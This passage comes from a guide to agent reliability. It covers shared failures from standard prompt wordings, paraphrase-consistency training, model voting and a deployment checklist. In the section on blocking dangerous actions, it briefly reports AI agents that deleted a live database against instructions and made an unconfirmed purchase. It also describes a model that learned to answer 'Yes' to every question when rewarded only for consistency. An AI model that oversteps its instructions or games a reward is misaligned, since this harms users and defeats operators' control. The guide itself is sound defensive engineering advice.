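A good standard wording can lower the average failure rate. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) tested 132,000 prompt variants and found that precise technical terms and explicit instructions made results steadier. An agent that rewrote prompts this way reduced the variance in performance on programming tasks by up to 40.7 percent.

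The drawback is that all customers now share whatever failures remain. The table compares three versions of the worked case.

| Text that reaches the agent | Average failure rate | Two users both fail | Risk to the next user after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each customer's own words | 10% | 4% | 40% |
| A standard wording no better than a typical one | 10% | 7% | 70% |
| A standard wording that avoids every failure keyed to wording | 6% | 3% | 50% |

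A typical wording brings the operator no gain on average and raises the next user's risk from 40 to 70 percent. An excellent wording also raises that risk, but only because the failures it removes were the ones less likely to recur for someone else. The operator should adopt the excellent wording because fewer users fail and fewer pairs of users fail together.

The operator can find out which case applies by testing the standard wording on many tasks before using it. That is easier than testing everything customers might write. Software that chooses at random among five typical wordings would reduce the shared risk from 70 to 46 percent, and a retry could use a wording that hasn't failed yet.

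Rewriting a request can also change the task. Li and colleagues matched 1,398 paraphrases to the nearest original instruction by comparing short strings of letters. The match was correct for 95.5 percent of them overall, but for only 75.7 percent of the paraphrases with a new sentence structure in one group of tasks, where the instructions differed only in how they described an object's location. A support system that turned "close my account" into a cancellation would make the same kind of mistake, and an agent that saw only the rewritten message couldn't notice it, so the operator should keep the customer's original message in the context and the logs.

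### Training for consistency

A developer can also train a model to respond the same way to every wording. A task may then succeed for everyone or fail for everyone, and the consistency score is perfect in both cases.

In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) trained a small medical model, MedGemma-4B, to give matching answers to paraphrases of yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. When they rewarded only consistency, the model learned to answer "Yes" to every question, and its accuracy fell to chance.

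They then rewarded correct answers as well. On 158 test questions, the share whose answers changed with the wording fell from 14.6 to 4.4 percent. Accuracy fell from 84.2 to 82.3 percent, a difference that could be chance. On X-rays from another source, the share of changed answers fell from 13.6 to 7.8 percent and accuracy rose from 66.4 to 69.4 percent.

The first result is less reassuring for an operator with many users. If answers change less often but accuracy stays the same, more of the errors must occur under both wordings. If each question had one paraphrase and the model was equally accurate on both versions, the earlier formula for disagreement, $2(m - J)$, implies that after one user got a wrong answer, the probability that a second user using the other wording would also get one rose from about 54 to 88 percent.

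Li and colleagues got better results by training the robot on correct actions for each paraphrase. Success with paraphrases rose from 47.6 to 83.6 percent, and it was also 83.6 percent with phrasings left out of training. A control model given the same amount of training on the original instructions reached only 50.8 percent with paraphrases, so the variety of wordings explains the difference. Success with the original instructions fell from 85.6 to 81.6 percent, which could be due to chance. An extra reward for consistency brought no measurable improvement.

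The researchers also checked that the robot wasn't ignoring its instructions altogether. When they gave it the instruction for a different task, it completed the original task in only 2.8 percent of trials. They acknowledge that it may still have learned to ignore smaller differences between instructions. The equivalent check for a support agent is to include similar requests with different meanings, such as "close my account", in the test and confirm that the agent still treats them differently.

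*Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) describes another method that rewards both agreement and correctness, for systems that look up documents before answering. Whichever method a developer uses, the operator should compare $m$, $J_{same}$ and $J_{para}$ before and after training. If $m$ stays the same and $J_{para}$ rises, the training has made failures more widely shared.

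### When the task itself fails

When a failure depends on the task's meaning, retrying, voting and rewording mostly waste runs. The operator has four main options, which work well together.

The first remedy is to fix the cause. If the cause is in the operator's own text, such as a tool description that makes deletion sound like the normal way to stop a payment, it is easy to edit. If it is in the model's weights, the operator may have to train the model further or wait for the developer to fix it. Either way, the operator should test the fix on wordings that nobody used while developing it.

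The second option is to block the dangerous action or require confirmation. This limits the harm from every kind of failure, including ones that no test has found. The software has to enforce the rule, because an agent can ignore an instruction. Rabanser and colleagues mention that Replit's AI assistant deleted a live database although its instructions forbade it, and that OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation. They leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1 percent.

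A confirmation message has to state the consequence. Customers who want to cancel a plan will agree to "Confirm cancellation?", but most would stop at "Delete your account and all 2,300 files?" If customers catch nine in ten wrongful deletions, the number falls from 500 a month to 50. Keeping deleted accounts for 30 days would let the operator reverse most of the remaining 50.

The third option, using a different model, helps only if that model succeeds where the first one fails, and it may not. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of questions, but a vote among 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent. In *Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?*, Rosales and Miret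 (2025) also found that voting across models usually scored between the best and worst models in the group. Asking one model the question in different ways worked better on their three sets of yes-or-no questions.

An operator should choose a second model by running it on the tasks that the first model fails, rather than by its average score. Of those tasks, the second model should receive only the ones it completes reliably.

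The fourth option, staged release, limits how many people a failure reaches but doesn't prevent it. Suppose a common task fails every time and 20,000 customers bring it each month. If the operator gives the new agent to 1 percent of customers, about seven will see the failure on the first day, and the operator can then withdraw the agent. A release this small is poor at finding problems with rare tasks. If 50 customers a month bring a task, the chance that any of them will be in the trial group is only about 40 percent.

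### A rule for deployment

Someone about to deploy an agent can take these steps in order:

1. List the actions that customers can't reverse. Block each one, require confirmation or add a delay, whatever the test results.
2. Run a crossed test with the deployment settings, and score each serious failure separately. Use the diagnosis table to identify the kind of failure.
3. Choose a remedy from the table below. For a mixture, start with the kind that causes the most harm.
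4. Test again with new wordings. Keep the change if $m$ falls and $J_{para}$ does not rise. If both rates rise, reject it. If one falls and the other rises, look at which tasks now fail for most users before deciding.
5. For each common task, estimate the number of failures on the busiest day. If it is more than the staff could put right, give that task to people until the agent improves.
6. Release the agent to a small share of customers, and expand only after enough of them have brought each important task. Stop if an irreversible failure gets past the safeguards.

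| Kind of failure | Remedies to try | Remedies that rarely help |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | A check followed by a retry, or a vote over repeats | Searching for a phrase to avoid |
| Keyed to wording | A retry or vote in new words, a tested standard wording, or training on correct examples in many wordings | Repeating the same text |
| Keyed to meaning | A fix to the tools, instructions or model, or a transfer to a person or to a model that completes the task | Retries, votes and rewordings |
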